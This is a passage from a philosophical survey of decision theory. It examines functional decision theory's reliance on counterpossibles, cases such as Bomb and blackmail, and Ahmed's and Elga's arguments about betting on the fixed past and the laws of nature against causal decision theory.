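If she is 90% confident that she will stay, she is equally confident that Death will be in Damascus. CDT then values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But as she grows more confident that she will flee, staying starts to look better. In Joyce's account of CDT, she deliberates until the two options look equally good, which happens when her credence in staying is 0.5005. Each then seems worth $499.50, although she knows that she will die whichever she chooses.

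FDT's analysis of this case is much simpler, and it recommends staying. If her function outputs "stay", Death is in Damascus and she gets nothing. If it outputs "flee", Death is in Aleppo and she loses a dollar.

Ahmed changed the case so that more than a dollar is at stake. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the agent can let a coin that Death cannot predict choose her city, which gives her an even chance of survival. Under CDT, at least one of staying and fleeing is worth $500 or more, because CDT treats Death's location as independent of her choice. The coin is worth only $499, so an agent who follows CDT does not buy it. Under FDT, staying and fleeing are both worth nothing, so an agent who follows FDT buys the coin.

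Causalists might have other ways of handling such cases than Joyce's. Soares and Levinstein therefore add a case in which no version of CDT that respects dominance can recommend the option they favor, which is to climb Mount Olympus. The climb costs $1,001, but if the agent dies there she may talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Immortality is worth $1,000. Climbing therefore gains her $500 if Death is on Olympus and loses her $1 if he isn't. Staying or fleeing gains her $1,000 if Death is on Olympus. If Death is anywhere else, at least one of them gains her $1,000 and neither loses her money. Soares and Levinstein conclude that both options dominate climbing. FDT and EDT recommend climbing, since Death will be wherever she goes and she will therefore gain $500.

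### The charge of impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares think these mistakes have a single source. When a two-boxer who faced a perfect predictor says she would have left with nothing if she had taken one box, she imagines that the predictor made an error. In their view, she imagines her body taking one box while the function that controls it still outputs two-boxing. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

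Causalists can accept this description. A calculator that shows the wrong answer has malfunctioned, which is unlikely but involves no contradiction. An agent's hand moving against her own decision procedure would be the same kind of malfunction. But FDT requires the agent to suppose something impossible. If a function outputs "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, and the agent has to suppose that it outputs "both boxes" for the same input, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159.

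Yudkowsky and Soares concede that both theories involve supposing something impossible, and say that the remaining difference is practical, since FDT agents get rich. They add that determinism makes talk of control equally puzzling for both theories, because a deterministic agent can perform only one act, just as a function can give only one output for a given input. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that only FDT has a problem with control, but it leaves open what else would be true if an FDT agent's function had a different output.

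### If the function had a different output

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities. FDT needs conditionals about impossibilities, which philosophers call counterpossibles. The standard semantics of Stalnaker and Lewis evaluates a conditional at the nearest possible worlds where its antecedent (the "if" clause) holds. Every counterpossible is true by default because there are no such worlds.

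This would ruin FDT. Soares and Levinstein also state its expected utility in terms of conditionals, weighting each state by the agent's credence that it would hold if her function gave a certain output. Suppose that the function in fact outputs "one box" and that the agent is certain of every mathematical truth, as standard probability theory requires. One-boxing is then worth $990,000. But both of these conditionals are trivially true:

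- If the function had output "both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty.
- If the function had output "both boxes", the opaque box would have been full.

She has a credence of 1 in each, so the formula values two-boxing at $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than it could pay. If the function in fact outputs "both boxes", the formula values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. It would therefore always favour the option the agent does not take.

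Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that mathematicians do suppose impossible things when they argue by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and stop there. An FDT agent who reasoned this way could conclude that the opaque box would contain a round square.

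Schwarz also doubts that an FDT agent's credences would still obey the laws of probability when she supposes that her decision function has a different output. She should remain certain of elementary arithmetic, because she needs it to calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic entails the function's actual output, and probability theory requires her to be certain of whatever her certainties entail, so she would have to be certain of the actual output while supposing a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from conditions on preference and belief, applies to FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

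Another difficulty is how much to change when supposing a different output. Suppose that FDT outputs one act in Newcomb's problem and another in an unrelated problem. If the agent supposes a different output in Newcomb's problem, should she hold the other output fixed? If she doesn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in the unrelated problem.

### Proposed repairs

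Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the standard semantics. In these worlds, a mathematical falsehood can be true without everything else being true. A counterpossible is then true if its consequent holds in the nearest impossible world where its antecedent holds, and many counterpossibles are false. Timothy Williamson defends the standard view, and Berto, French, Priest and Ripley replied to him in 2018. Logicians still propose new systems, such as *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Alexander Kocurek treats FDT's need for an account of these conditionals as a problem separate from its counterintuitive advice.

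FDT requires more than a logic that makes some counterpossibles false, because it also requires particular ones to be true. In the nearest world where the function outputs "both boxes", the predictor must have foreseen it, while physics and unrelated facts such as the price of bread stay the same. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill doubts that such a world is the nearest one. He argues that if one truth of arithmetic failed, either all of mathematics would be different or every statement would be true. Physics relies on mathematics, so the resulting world might not contain atoms. A defender of FDT can stipulate a measure of nearness that avoids this, but she would then be choosing the measure to fit the verdicts she already wants.

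Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the semantics by taking the graph as given. They note that mathematicians reason sensibly about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This shows that people can reason about mathematics when they don't know the answer, but the agent has to evaluate the outputs her function does not give even when she can work out which one it does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning these graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. CDT needs a graph too, but Judea Pearl and others have worked out how to learn causal graphs from data.

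Another approach uses logical uncertainty. An agent who doesn't yet know what her function will output could assign a credence to each possible output and ask how likely the box is to be full given each. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on MacAskill's draft, says that researchers can do this with a method called logical induction, but that the result is closer to EDT and behaves like FDT only in some problems. He also mentions a proof-based theory that treats an output as possible if the agent cannot prove otherwise. It gives a deterministic agent a well-defined set of options, though so far only in simplified models. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) offers an informal scheme that Leong hoped to see formalised.

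Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. This works well enough for a predictor who studied her, because the predictor would have found a different kind of agent. It doesn't help with a twin on the far side of the universe, because if she were a different kind of agent, she would no longer compute the same function as her twin, and nothing suggests the twin would be different too.

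The most recent proposal, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), is more modest. It sets counterpossibles aside and doesn't try to define in the abstract when two algorithms are the same. It is meant to avoid Schwarz's and MacAskill's theoretical objections by giving up the aim of a general theory of logical dependence. FDT still has no agreed account of why a twin's choice depends on the agent's own.

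### Blackmail and the bomb

Even with a perfect theory of counterpossibles, FDT would give some strange advice. Schwarz imagines an agent who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable predictor who targets people she expects to pay, and the agent will never be in a similar situation again. FDT tells the agent to refuse, because someone who refuses is unlikely to face blackmail in the first place. Schwarz replies that the agent is already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

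Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of advice. In their version, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. An agent who would pay always loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses $900 on average. Under FDT, the agent should refuse even after receiving the letter, when she can see that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

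Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he thinks FDT does even worse in another case. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So FDT tells him to have children. Like the hitchhiker, he accepts a loss for the sake of a benefit, but he has had this benefit since birth and owes nobody for it.

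MacAskill's best-known case involves a much greater loss. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying it had predicted she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

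According to MacAskill, FDT tells her to take the left box and burn. If the function outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in the left box, so she saves $100. With these odds, FDT would recommend the right box only if burning to death were worse for her than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that a decision theory should at least satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option would bring should take the best one.

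Demski replies that FDT is meant to achieve the best result according to the probabilities used to set up the problem. By that standard, taking the left box is an excellent policy, and the agent is like a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and then complains that it was a bad bet. But a gambler who has lost can't withdraw the bet, whereas this agent can still take the right box. The comparison shows why she might have wanted to commit herself beforehand, but not why she should take the left box and burn if she never made that commitment.

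Another commenter noticed that the story leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the predictor never computed what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. She can then take the right box without affecting the prediction, and a theory like FDT also recommends this. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person, as in Neal's argument about simulated choosers. Someone who cares equally about both might then take the left box. But a selfish agent should take the right box, because only the real person can burn. The commenter, who is sympathetic to the updateless theory, concedes that it can't accommodate this kind of selfishness and that people plausibly have it.

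So FDT has a partial reply to Bomb, but the objection still applies to a selfish agent if the predictor's simulation of her saw what she sees. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* treats such cases as a by-product of prediction. A predictor who considers what someone would do in a situation that may never arise is in effect playing a game with her, and a strategy that does well overall can look irrational in one unlikely branch of the game. This explains the strategy's appeal, but MacAskill's objection concerns an agent who knows she is in the unlikely branch.

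### Which function is it?

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer and leaves it off every negative one. The calculator computes the negative of each sum if the sign has its usual meaning, but does ordinary addition if the sign marks positive numbers in that country. The physical process is the same on both interpretations. But if FDT requires the predictor to compute the agent's own function, an agent whose predictor works like this should take one box on one interpretation and both boxes on the other.

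A defender could require only that the output of one calculator fix the output of the other, whether or not they compute the same function. This looser test would make the reversed sign harmless, but it would also bring in things that are plainly irrelevant. MacAskill points out that on most accounts, a physical process carries out very many computations at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's function under a suitable mapping, FDT might imply that she should treat the economy as depending on her choice. Requiring the same function, however, leaves out predictors that FDT is meant to include.

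Demski answers that he needs facts about computation anyway, because he thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes. This will persuade only people who already hold that view of the mind, and they still need to explain which computations count. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that, even with a solution to the problem of counterpossibles, a version of FDT with no account of similarity would cooperate reliably only with exact copies of itself, down to the source code.

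Many predictors are nothing like copies of the agent. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. This predictor does not represent the agent's function, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes, although the correlation may be just as strong. Neal describes a similar statistical predictor, and says that any complaint that CDT makes its followers poorer in that case applies equally to FDT. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against such crude predictors. He also suggests that the agent's choice might be weakly linked to those of other Scots, if some of them grew up with the same fairy tale and it shaped how they all reason. But for people who take one box because the predictor is usually right, how it works makes no difference.

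The mechanism can also change by degrees. MacAskill starts with a physical process that causes both one-boxing and a full box, and gradually makes it more like an agent making predictions. At some point a tiny physical change will switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Demski says that every theory has such switches, since a small change in probabilities can also change CDT's advice. But when CDT's advice changes this way, the two options are nearly equal in value. If logical dependence is all or nothing, the advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing under FDT jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 with a 99% accurate predictor. FDT could avoid the jump if dependence came in degrees, but that again requires a theory of similarity.

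FDT's supporters face the same uncertainty when they draw a graph. In Egan's Psychopath Button, Soares and Levinstein assume that what Paul's function would output in various circumstances determines whether he is a psychopath. On that graph, pressing the button would make him one, so FDT implies that he shouldn't press it. They acknowledge another graph, on which being a psychopath influences what he does but his function doesn't determine whether he is one. The details of the case don't determine which graph is right, and FDT has no method for finding out.

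### Causation, a rival to it, or evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal and logical dependence as two forms of one relation. Their mathematics supports the comparison, because the function's output has the same place in the graph as a common cause of the act and the prediction. Sometimes there is an actual common cause. If the predictor examined the agent's brain, her disposition to choose a certain way helped cause the prediction. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett counts only causal dependence but has the agent evaluate policies, so that what predictors and simulations do can vary with her policy. Barnett also has to explain what a policy is and when it exists.

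Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe have no common cause of this kind. The sum they compute has no date or location, and no signal passes from it to either machine. An experimenter can type in other numbers and check that the calculators still agree, but nobody can change what 6288 + 1048 adds up to and see whether their outputs change. So logical dependence isn't a kind of causation in CDT's sense.

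Schwarz considers whether FDT might still be a version of CDT. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper all asked what would happen if the agent performed an act, and FDT might seem only to answer that question differently. But when FDT recommends refusing the blackmailer, it relies mainly on situations where there is no blackmail and the agent never refuses. A theory about what would happen if she refused could not rely on those situations, because it would consider only situations in which she refuses.

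The remaining possibility is that logical dependence is just strong evidence. The reading on one calculator is evidence about the reading on the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention colleagues who hope for an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on her function's output. This version would sometimes differ from FDT in what it recommends. In Neal's revised lesion case, the lesion changes which decision rule people follow, so an agent who learns that her function outputs "smoke" could conclude that she probably has the lesion. Neal thinks that FDT should still recommend smoking, which requires ignoring that evidence.

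Logical dependence is better understood as a constraint that explains some of the evidence. Two working machines that compute the same function must give the same output for the same input, whether or not anyone knows it. This constraint is symmetrical, so it gives the Paris calculator no more control over the Tokyo one than the Tokyo one has over it, and the same is true of an agent and her twin. In FDT, the agent supposes that her function has a different output and works out what else would follow. This step turns agreement into something like control, but there is still no agreed theory of how to do it.

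## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

An agent who follows FDT has to suppose that her decision function gives an output it cannot give. Causal theorists are in a similar position if determinism is true. An agent who raised her hand could then have kept it down only if the distant past had been different or something had broken the actual laws of nature.

CDT seems to require an agent to hold the distant past and the laws of nature fixed, since she influences neither. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, explains that she can't, because facts outside her control can together entail a fact that she does control. If determinism is true, the past and the laws entail whether she raises her hand, so nobody can hold both fixed and still vary what she does.

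This rarely matters, because people's plans don't depend on exactly how particles were arranged long ago. Arif Ahmed devised bets that do depend on it.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed discusses a case he calls Betting on the Past. In one version, an agent is almost certain that determinism is true. She must take one of two bets on Q, the proposition that the distant past and the actual laws of nature together determine her to take bet A.

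| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |
| Bet B | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |

She influences neither the past nor the laws, so she seems to have no influence on whether Q is true. If q is her credence in Q, then

U(A) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10

U(B) = q × 10 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 11q − 1

and B is better by $9 for every value of q. But if she takes B, the past and the laws did not determine her to take A, so Q is false and she loses $1. If she takes A and determinism is true, Q is true and she wins $1. EDT values A at almost $1 and B at −$1, so it recommends A.

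In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that such a case refutes CDT, because CDT ranks a bet the agent is certain to lose above one she is certain to win. The argument assumes soft determinism, which Ahmed defines in *Causal Decision Theory is false* as the view that the agent is free to take either bet, although at every past time there was already a cause that determined which one she takes. Someone who thinks determinism rules out free choice can reply that the agent has nothing to decide.

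How the bets pay out also matters. Gallow points out that if a bookmaker works out whether Q is true by watching which bet the agent takes, then the agent does influence the payment, even if she has no influence on Q. A bookmaker who measures the early universe might miss differences too small for the instruments to detect. To avoid these complications, Gallow supposes that an omniscient deity offers the bets and pays in the afterlife.

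A causalist can defend B as two-boxers defend their choice against a perfect predictor. Once the agent has taken B, she knows that Q is false and that A would have cost her $10, so she did well to lose only $1. Kment, who takes both boxes in many Newcomb problems, finds choosing B indefensible. He compares it to betting that one is not making that very bet. The defence also relies on a world in which she takes A although the actual past and laws determined that she would take B, whereas in most versions of Newcomb's problem a mistaken prediction is very unlikely but breaks no law of nature.

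### Two ways to suppose a different act

Whether CDT recommends B depends on what would have happened if she had taken A. Philosophers who work with causal counterfactuals have given two main accounts of this.

David Lewis proposed in 1979 imagining a world that matches ours until shortly before the act. A small violation of our laws, which Lewis called a miracle, then leads the agent to act differently, after which our laws hold again. Cian Dorr, Jeremy Goodman and others instead imagine a world that obeys our laws throughout. Its past differs from ours all the way back, but only in microscopic detail until around the time of the choice. Because the visible past is the same, a causalist who accepts this account can still hold an ordinary predictor's forecast fixed and take both boxes.

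On the small-miracle account, Q's truth does not vary with her choice. If the past and the actual laws determined her to take B, then if a miracle made her take A, Q would still be false and she would lose $10. CDT therefore recommends B. On the different-past account, if she took A, the past would have been one that leads to A under the actual laws, so Q would be true and she would win $1. If she took B, Q would be false and she would lose $1. CDT then recommends A.

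The different-past account thus leads to the better advice, but it makes the theory less clearly causal. As Gallow notes, Dorr does not claim that these counterfactuals describe causal influence, while Barry Loewer and David Albert treat them as a guide to what an agent controls. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks Dorr makes a strong case that the past depends counterfactually on the present, and reports that Ahmed objects to basing a decision theory on counterfactual dependence that is not causal. If the act does not influence the past, someone who takes A because the past depends on it is relying on something other than causal influence. A causalist could reply that the act does cause the difference in the past, as an agency theory of causation might allow.

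Hedden uses a slightly different bet to argue that his counterfactual theory is better than CDT. In his version, Q concerns the laws of whatever world one is considering, not the actual laws. Nobody can then take B while Q is true, even by a miracle, so B's $10 prize is irrelevant. Hedden argues that Lewis's theory would still treat Q and its denial as dependency hypotheses, because the initial state and the laws are beyond the agent's control. He also argues that, even on the small-miracle account, someone who in fact takes B would have won $1 by taking A. The laws of the miracle world would be our laws with an exception for the miracle, and they would determine her to take A.

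Gallow rejects both claims. Lewis required a dependency hypothesis not to vary with the act, but Q does vary in this version, since someone who takes A would have made Q false by taking B. Lewis also counted only regularities as laws, so a one-off exception would not be a law. The laws of the miracle world would therefore leave her act unsettled, Q would be false, and A would lose $10. There are two dependency hypotheses:

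- A would win $1 and B would lose $1. She is almost certain that this is true if she takes A.
- A would lose $10 and B would lose $1. She is almost certain that this is true if she takes B.

If her credence in the first is x, then A is worth 11x − 10 and B is worth −1. CDT recommends A only if x is above 9/11, or about 0.82. So Gallow is right that Lewis's theory and the counterfactual theory agree here. But on the small-miracle account, both recommend B, which loses a dollar, to an agent who doubts that she will take A.

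### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's second case is less contrived. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe a scientist who has excellent evidence for a deterministic theory of physics, D. She is about to publish a paper on D, and can either endorse or deny it in the conclusion. She cares only about being right. Surely she should endorse D if she thinks it more likely true than false.

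On the small-miracle account, CDT gives a different answer. Suppose that D is true and that she endorses it. Had she denied it, she would have acted differently given the same past. D rules this out, so D would have been false and her denial correct. Let her credence in D be 0.95 and her credence that she will endorse D be 0.9, independently of whether D is true. We also assume that if D is false, it would be false whatever she wrote.

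| What is actually the case | Credence | If she endorsed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she endorses it | 0.855 | Right | Right |
| D is true and she denies it | 0.095 | Wrong | Wrong |
| D is false | 0.05 | Wrong | Right |

If being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, endorsing D is worth 0.855 and denying it 0.905. Her strong evidence for D doesn't favor endorsing it, because the two options are worth the same whenever D is true.

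Schwarz gives a related argument that holds the past fixed and doesn't rely on miracles. Suppose the past is such that D would lead her to endorse D. If she denies D, then D must be false, so she is certainly right. If she endorses D, she is only very probably right. Now suppose the past is such that D would lead her to deny D. If she endorses D, then D must be false, so she is certainly wrong. If she denies D, she has some chance of being right. Denying D is therefore better in both cases.

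The different-past account gives the right advice, since it implies that if she had acted otherwise, the laws would still have held. But Williamson and Sandgren show that it fails in a parallel case. The scientist now has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain exact state, and she is convinced of determinism. Suppose the claim about that state is true and she is going to endorse it. On this account, if she had denied it, the past would have been slightly different, so the universe would never have been in exactly that state and her denial would have been correct. CDT therefore permits her to deny a claim she is nearly certain is true.

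One might object that no experiment could confirm an exact state of the whole universe. Williamson and Sandgren think causalists can't fairly make this objection, since Newcomb's problem is also far-fetched. Kment gives a counterexample that doesn't need such evidence. He changes Ahmed's bet so that Q concerns the past as it actually was, together with whatever laws hold. On the different-past account, neither the laws nor that actual state would vary with her act, so Q would not vary either. CDT again recommends B, and anyone who takes it loses. The different-past account therefore only changes which bets CDT gets wrong.

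### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) shows that no other account of supposition would do better. His proof covers every theory that values an option by supposing that the agent takes it and then averaging the values of the possible outcomes. These theories include EDT, which supposes an act by conditioning on it, and the causal theories of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce, which suppose it in other ways. Elga requires only that supposing an act produce coherent probabilities that make the act certain, and that the same starting credences and act always produce the same result.

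He uses two cases with the same agent, whose credence in D is above 0.5. In the first, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping it down, and she wants only to be right. In the second, she cares about H, the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gains M if H is true, and a further T if she keeps her hand down. If M is a million dollars and T is a thousand, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the truth of H in place of the box being full.

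A causalist thinks the agent should raise her hand in the first case, since she believes D is true. In the second, the causalist thinks she should keep it down, since she doesn't influence what happened in 1900 and T is extra money. The table gives her probabilities after she supposes each act.

| Supposed act | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
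| She keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If H and D are both true, she must raise her hand, and if D is true but H is false, she must keep it down. The proof then has three steps.

1. In the first case, raising her hand is right if D is true, which has probability a. Keeping it down is right if D is false, which has probability d + f. The causalist's verdict requires a > d + f.
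2. In the second case, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. The causalist wants her to keep it down however small T is compared with M, which requires a + b ≤ d.
3. Since b and f cannot be negative, the second step implies that a is no greater than d, while the first implies that it is greater. Both cannot be true.

Elga also proves that if the agent's credence in D is above 0.5, no form of supposition can leave the probabilities of both D and H unchanged. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so D is at most as probable as H. On the supposition that she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so D is at most as probable as not-H. If neither supposition changes the probability of D or H, her credence in D is no higher than her credence in H or her credence in not-H. These add up to 1, so her credence in D is at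 most 0.5.

This rules out a simple reading of the principle that one should hold fixed whatever one doesn't influence. A causalist has to give up either one of the two verdicts or the idea that a single form of supposition gives both. Elga thinks all three options are defensible and regrets having to choose. EDT and the different-past version of CDT give up the second verdict, and the small-miracle version gives up the first. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory gives both verdicts because it doesn't use supposition in this way. But Elga notes that it faces challenges, and Kment thinks it has counterexamples.

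### Denying that there is a choice

In 2016, James Joyce defended CDT against a version of the bet on the past in which the agent is not quite certain of determinism. If determinism is true, only one of the bets is compatible with the past and the laws, and Joyce says the agent is not really facing a choice. He concludes that she should compare the options only on the assumption that determinism is false. On that assumption, B is the better bet.

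Kment thinks this gives absurd advice when the bet is on determinism itself. An agent is very confident that determinism is true and must choose one of these bets.

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | Wins $1,000,000 | Wins nothing |
| Bet against it | Loses $1,000,000 | Wins $1 |

If she ignores the first column, she should bet against determinism for the sake of a dollar, even though she expects to lose a million. The example seems decisive against Joyce's rule as a general principle, because even if determinism is true, she has to answer the bookmaker and which bet she takes still matters to her. Joyce could reply that his claim concerned Ahmed's bet and that this case is different, but he would need to explain why she may ignore determinism in that case and not in this one.

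### Setting aside what cannot happen

Williamson and Sandgren want CDT to give advice even to an agent who is certain of determinism. They first require that the laws would be the same whatever she did. One way to do this uses impossible worlds, as the philosopher Daniel Nolan has proposed. Suppose D and the past determine that the scientist endorses D. The nearest world where she denies D then has the same past and laws, even though together they make her denial impossible. D is still true there, so her denial is wrong. Endorsing D is then worth 0.95 to her and denying it 0.05.

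This repair makes CDT more like FDT, which needs impossible worlds to determine what would follow if a function had a different output. A causalist who accepts the repair can still object to the particular impossibilities that an FDT agent must suppose, but not to supposing impossibilities in general.

Their other method keeps to possible worlds and reads the scientist's claim as being about the laws of the actual world. Acting differently would not change what those laws are, so endorsing D is again right exactly when D is actually true. Williamson and Sandgren argue that if the claim were instead about whatever laws would hold if she acted, she would not face a coherent decision, because how her options would turn out would depend on what she did. Setting that reading aside loses little, since scientists seem to care about the actual laws.

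Neither method helps with Ahmed's bet on the past. If Q stays the same whatever the agent does, B is still better by $9. Williamson and Sandgren illustrate the problem with a bet that costs the agent $10 if she actually takes it and pays her $100 if she actually doesn't. If she declines, she neither gains nor loses. On their second method, CDT holds fixed whether she actually takes the bet. If her credence that she will take it is c, the bet's expected value under CDT is 100 − 110c dollars, so CDT recommends taking it whenever c is below about 0.91. But if she takes it, she is certain to lose $10.

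*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) proposes selective causal decision theory as a solution. Under this theory, an agent ignores any outcome that she knows would break the actual laws and spreads its probability over the rest. In Ahmed's bet, she ignores losing $10 with A and winning $10 with B. That leaves a gain of $1 for A and a loss of $1 for B, so she takes A.

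Kment replies with a version of the bet that involves a coin tossed yesterday, which had a 60% chance of landing tails. The agent hasn't seen how it landed. A pays $1 if Q is true and the coin landed tails, and B pays $1 if Q is true or the coin landed heads. An agent who takes A makes it certain that Q is true and wins 60% of the time, while one who takes B wins 40% of the time. But each bet can be won or lost without breaking any law, so selective CDT sets no outcome aside and agrees with ordinary CDT that A wins with probability 0.6q and B with probability 0.6q + 0.4. It therefore recommends B, although A gives the agent a better chance of winning.

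Williamson and Sandgren could reply by dividing the possibilities more finely, so that taking B while Q is true is a separate possibility to ignore, even though the agent could also win by getting heads. This gives the right answer but brings their theory closer to Kment's, which builds the restriction into the value of every option.

Kment calls a fact unaffected if it does not lie causally downstream of the agent's decision. The laws and the past are unaffected. He proposes that she evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts. Let w be her credence, on that assumption, that those facts determine whether she takes option A. The value of A is then

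w × (its value under EDT if they do) + (1 − w) × (its value under CDT if they don't).

An agent who is certain of determinism has w = 1, so she follows EDT and takes A in Ahmed's bet. Kment's theory also handles the version with the coin. He gets these results by giving up dominance reasoning wherever the unaffected facts might determine the act.

This has a large effect on Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. If she is certain that the past and the laws leave her choice open, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that they determine it, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment accepts this jump, even though the past might give one option a 99.99% chance in the first situation and a 100% chance in the second. He points out that the relevant probabilities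 jump as well. If the past leaves both options open, she can infer nothing about the box from the assumption that one of them is possible, but if the past determines her choice, she can infer from the same assumption which option she will take.

This matters even to an agent who is not certain of determinism. Suppose she thinks each choice equally likely at the outset and expects the predictor to be 99% accurate whether or not the past determines what she does. With the figures above, Kment's formula favours one-boxing as soon as her credence that the past and the laws determine her choice is above about 0.2%. Few two-boxers can be that sure of indeterminism. Kment set out to keep what is right in CDT, but in practice his theory would lead most two-boxers to take only one box.

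It also sometimes recommends denying what one believes. In another of his cases, the agent knows that exactly one of three messages is true:

- D is true, and the past leads her to deny it (credence 0.6).
- D is true, and the past leads her to endorse it (0.1).
- D is false, and the laws leave her choice open (0.3).

Her credence in D is 0.7. To evaluate endorsing D, she sets aside the first message, leaving a 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4 chance that she would be right. To evaluate denying D, she sets aside the second, leaving a 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 chance that she would be right. Kment's theory therefore recommends denying D, which he finds plausible on reflection. But in his example, her credence that she is right would be 0.7 if she learned that she had endorsed D, and only 0.3 if she learned that she had denied it. Kment regards this difference as mere evidence about matters she can't affect, and a defender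 of B would dismiss the evidence in Ahmed's bet in the same way.

### Changing what the agent holds fixed

McNamara agrees that rational agents attend to the causal consequences of their acts, and blames CDT's trouble on a failure to recognise that counterfactuals depend on context. According to Gallow, McNamara thinks that in decisions like these, causal counterfactuals need not hold fixed either the initial conditions or the laws. In Hedden's bet, A would win $1 and B would lose $1, so the agent takes A.

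A theory like this can escape Elga's proof, because the agent may suppose an act in different ways in different contexts. She could hold the laws fixed when she bets on D and the past fixed when she bets on H. Elga worries that a defender of the theory would need to specify how the decision determines the context, which is difficult in mixed cases. Suppose raising her hand endorses D for a prize of $2,000 but also gives up the extra $1,000 in the second case. She can't hold both the laws and the past fixed, and it matters which she chooses because a million dollars depends on H.

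Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to solve the problem by looking at the agent's credences instead. Elga starts both calculations from the same credences. But under CDT, an agent's expectations about what she will do can change as she deliberates, and those changes can affect her credences about the past.

Suppose a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. She starts with a credence of 0.75 that she will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. As she decides to stay, she becomes more confident that the $10 is there. Suppose instead that a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and that there is a further $5 in Secaucus whatever it predicted. Going is now better by $5 at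 every credence. From the same starting credence, CDT recommends staying in the first case and going in the second, and by the time she acts, her credences in the two cases differ.

Fusco thinks the same thing happens in Elga's cases. When the agent bets on D, she can become confident that she will raise her hand and that the past led her to do so, and when she bets on H, she becomes confident that she will keep her hand down. The proof shows only that the same final credences cannot justify both acts.

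This is a good account of how deliberation changes credences, but it doesn't seem to answer Elga. If the agent holds the past fixed, H has the same probability whichever act she supposes, so a + b = d in the table. Then a cannot be greater than d + f, and denying D is at least as good as endorsing it, whatever credences she ends up with. To make endorsing D better, she must also stop holding the past fixed, so Fusco too would have to change the form of supposition from one case to the other. Shifting credences don't help with Ahmed's bet either, because B is better by $9 for every value of q. Fusco says the theory need not settle whether the past or the laws would have been different, but its advice in these cases depends on which it is.

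Gallow's own view is that neither would have been. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow develops a semantics on which both of these can be true of a deterministic world:

- If she had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws.
- If she had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.

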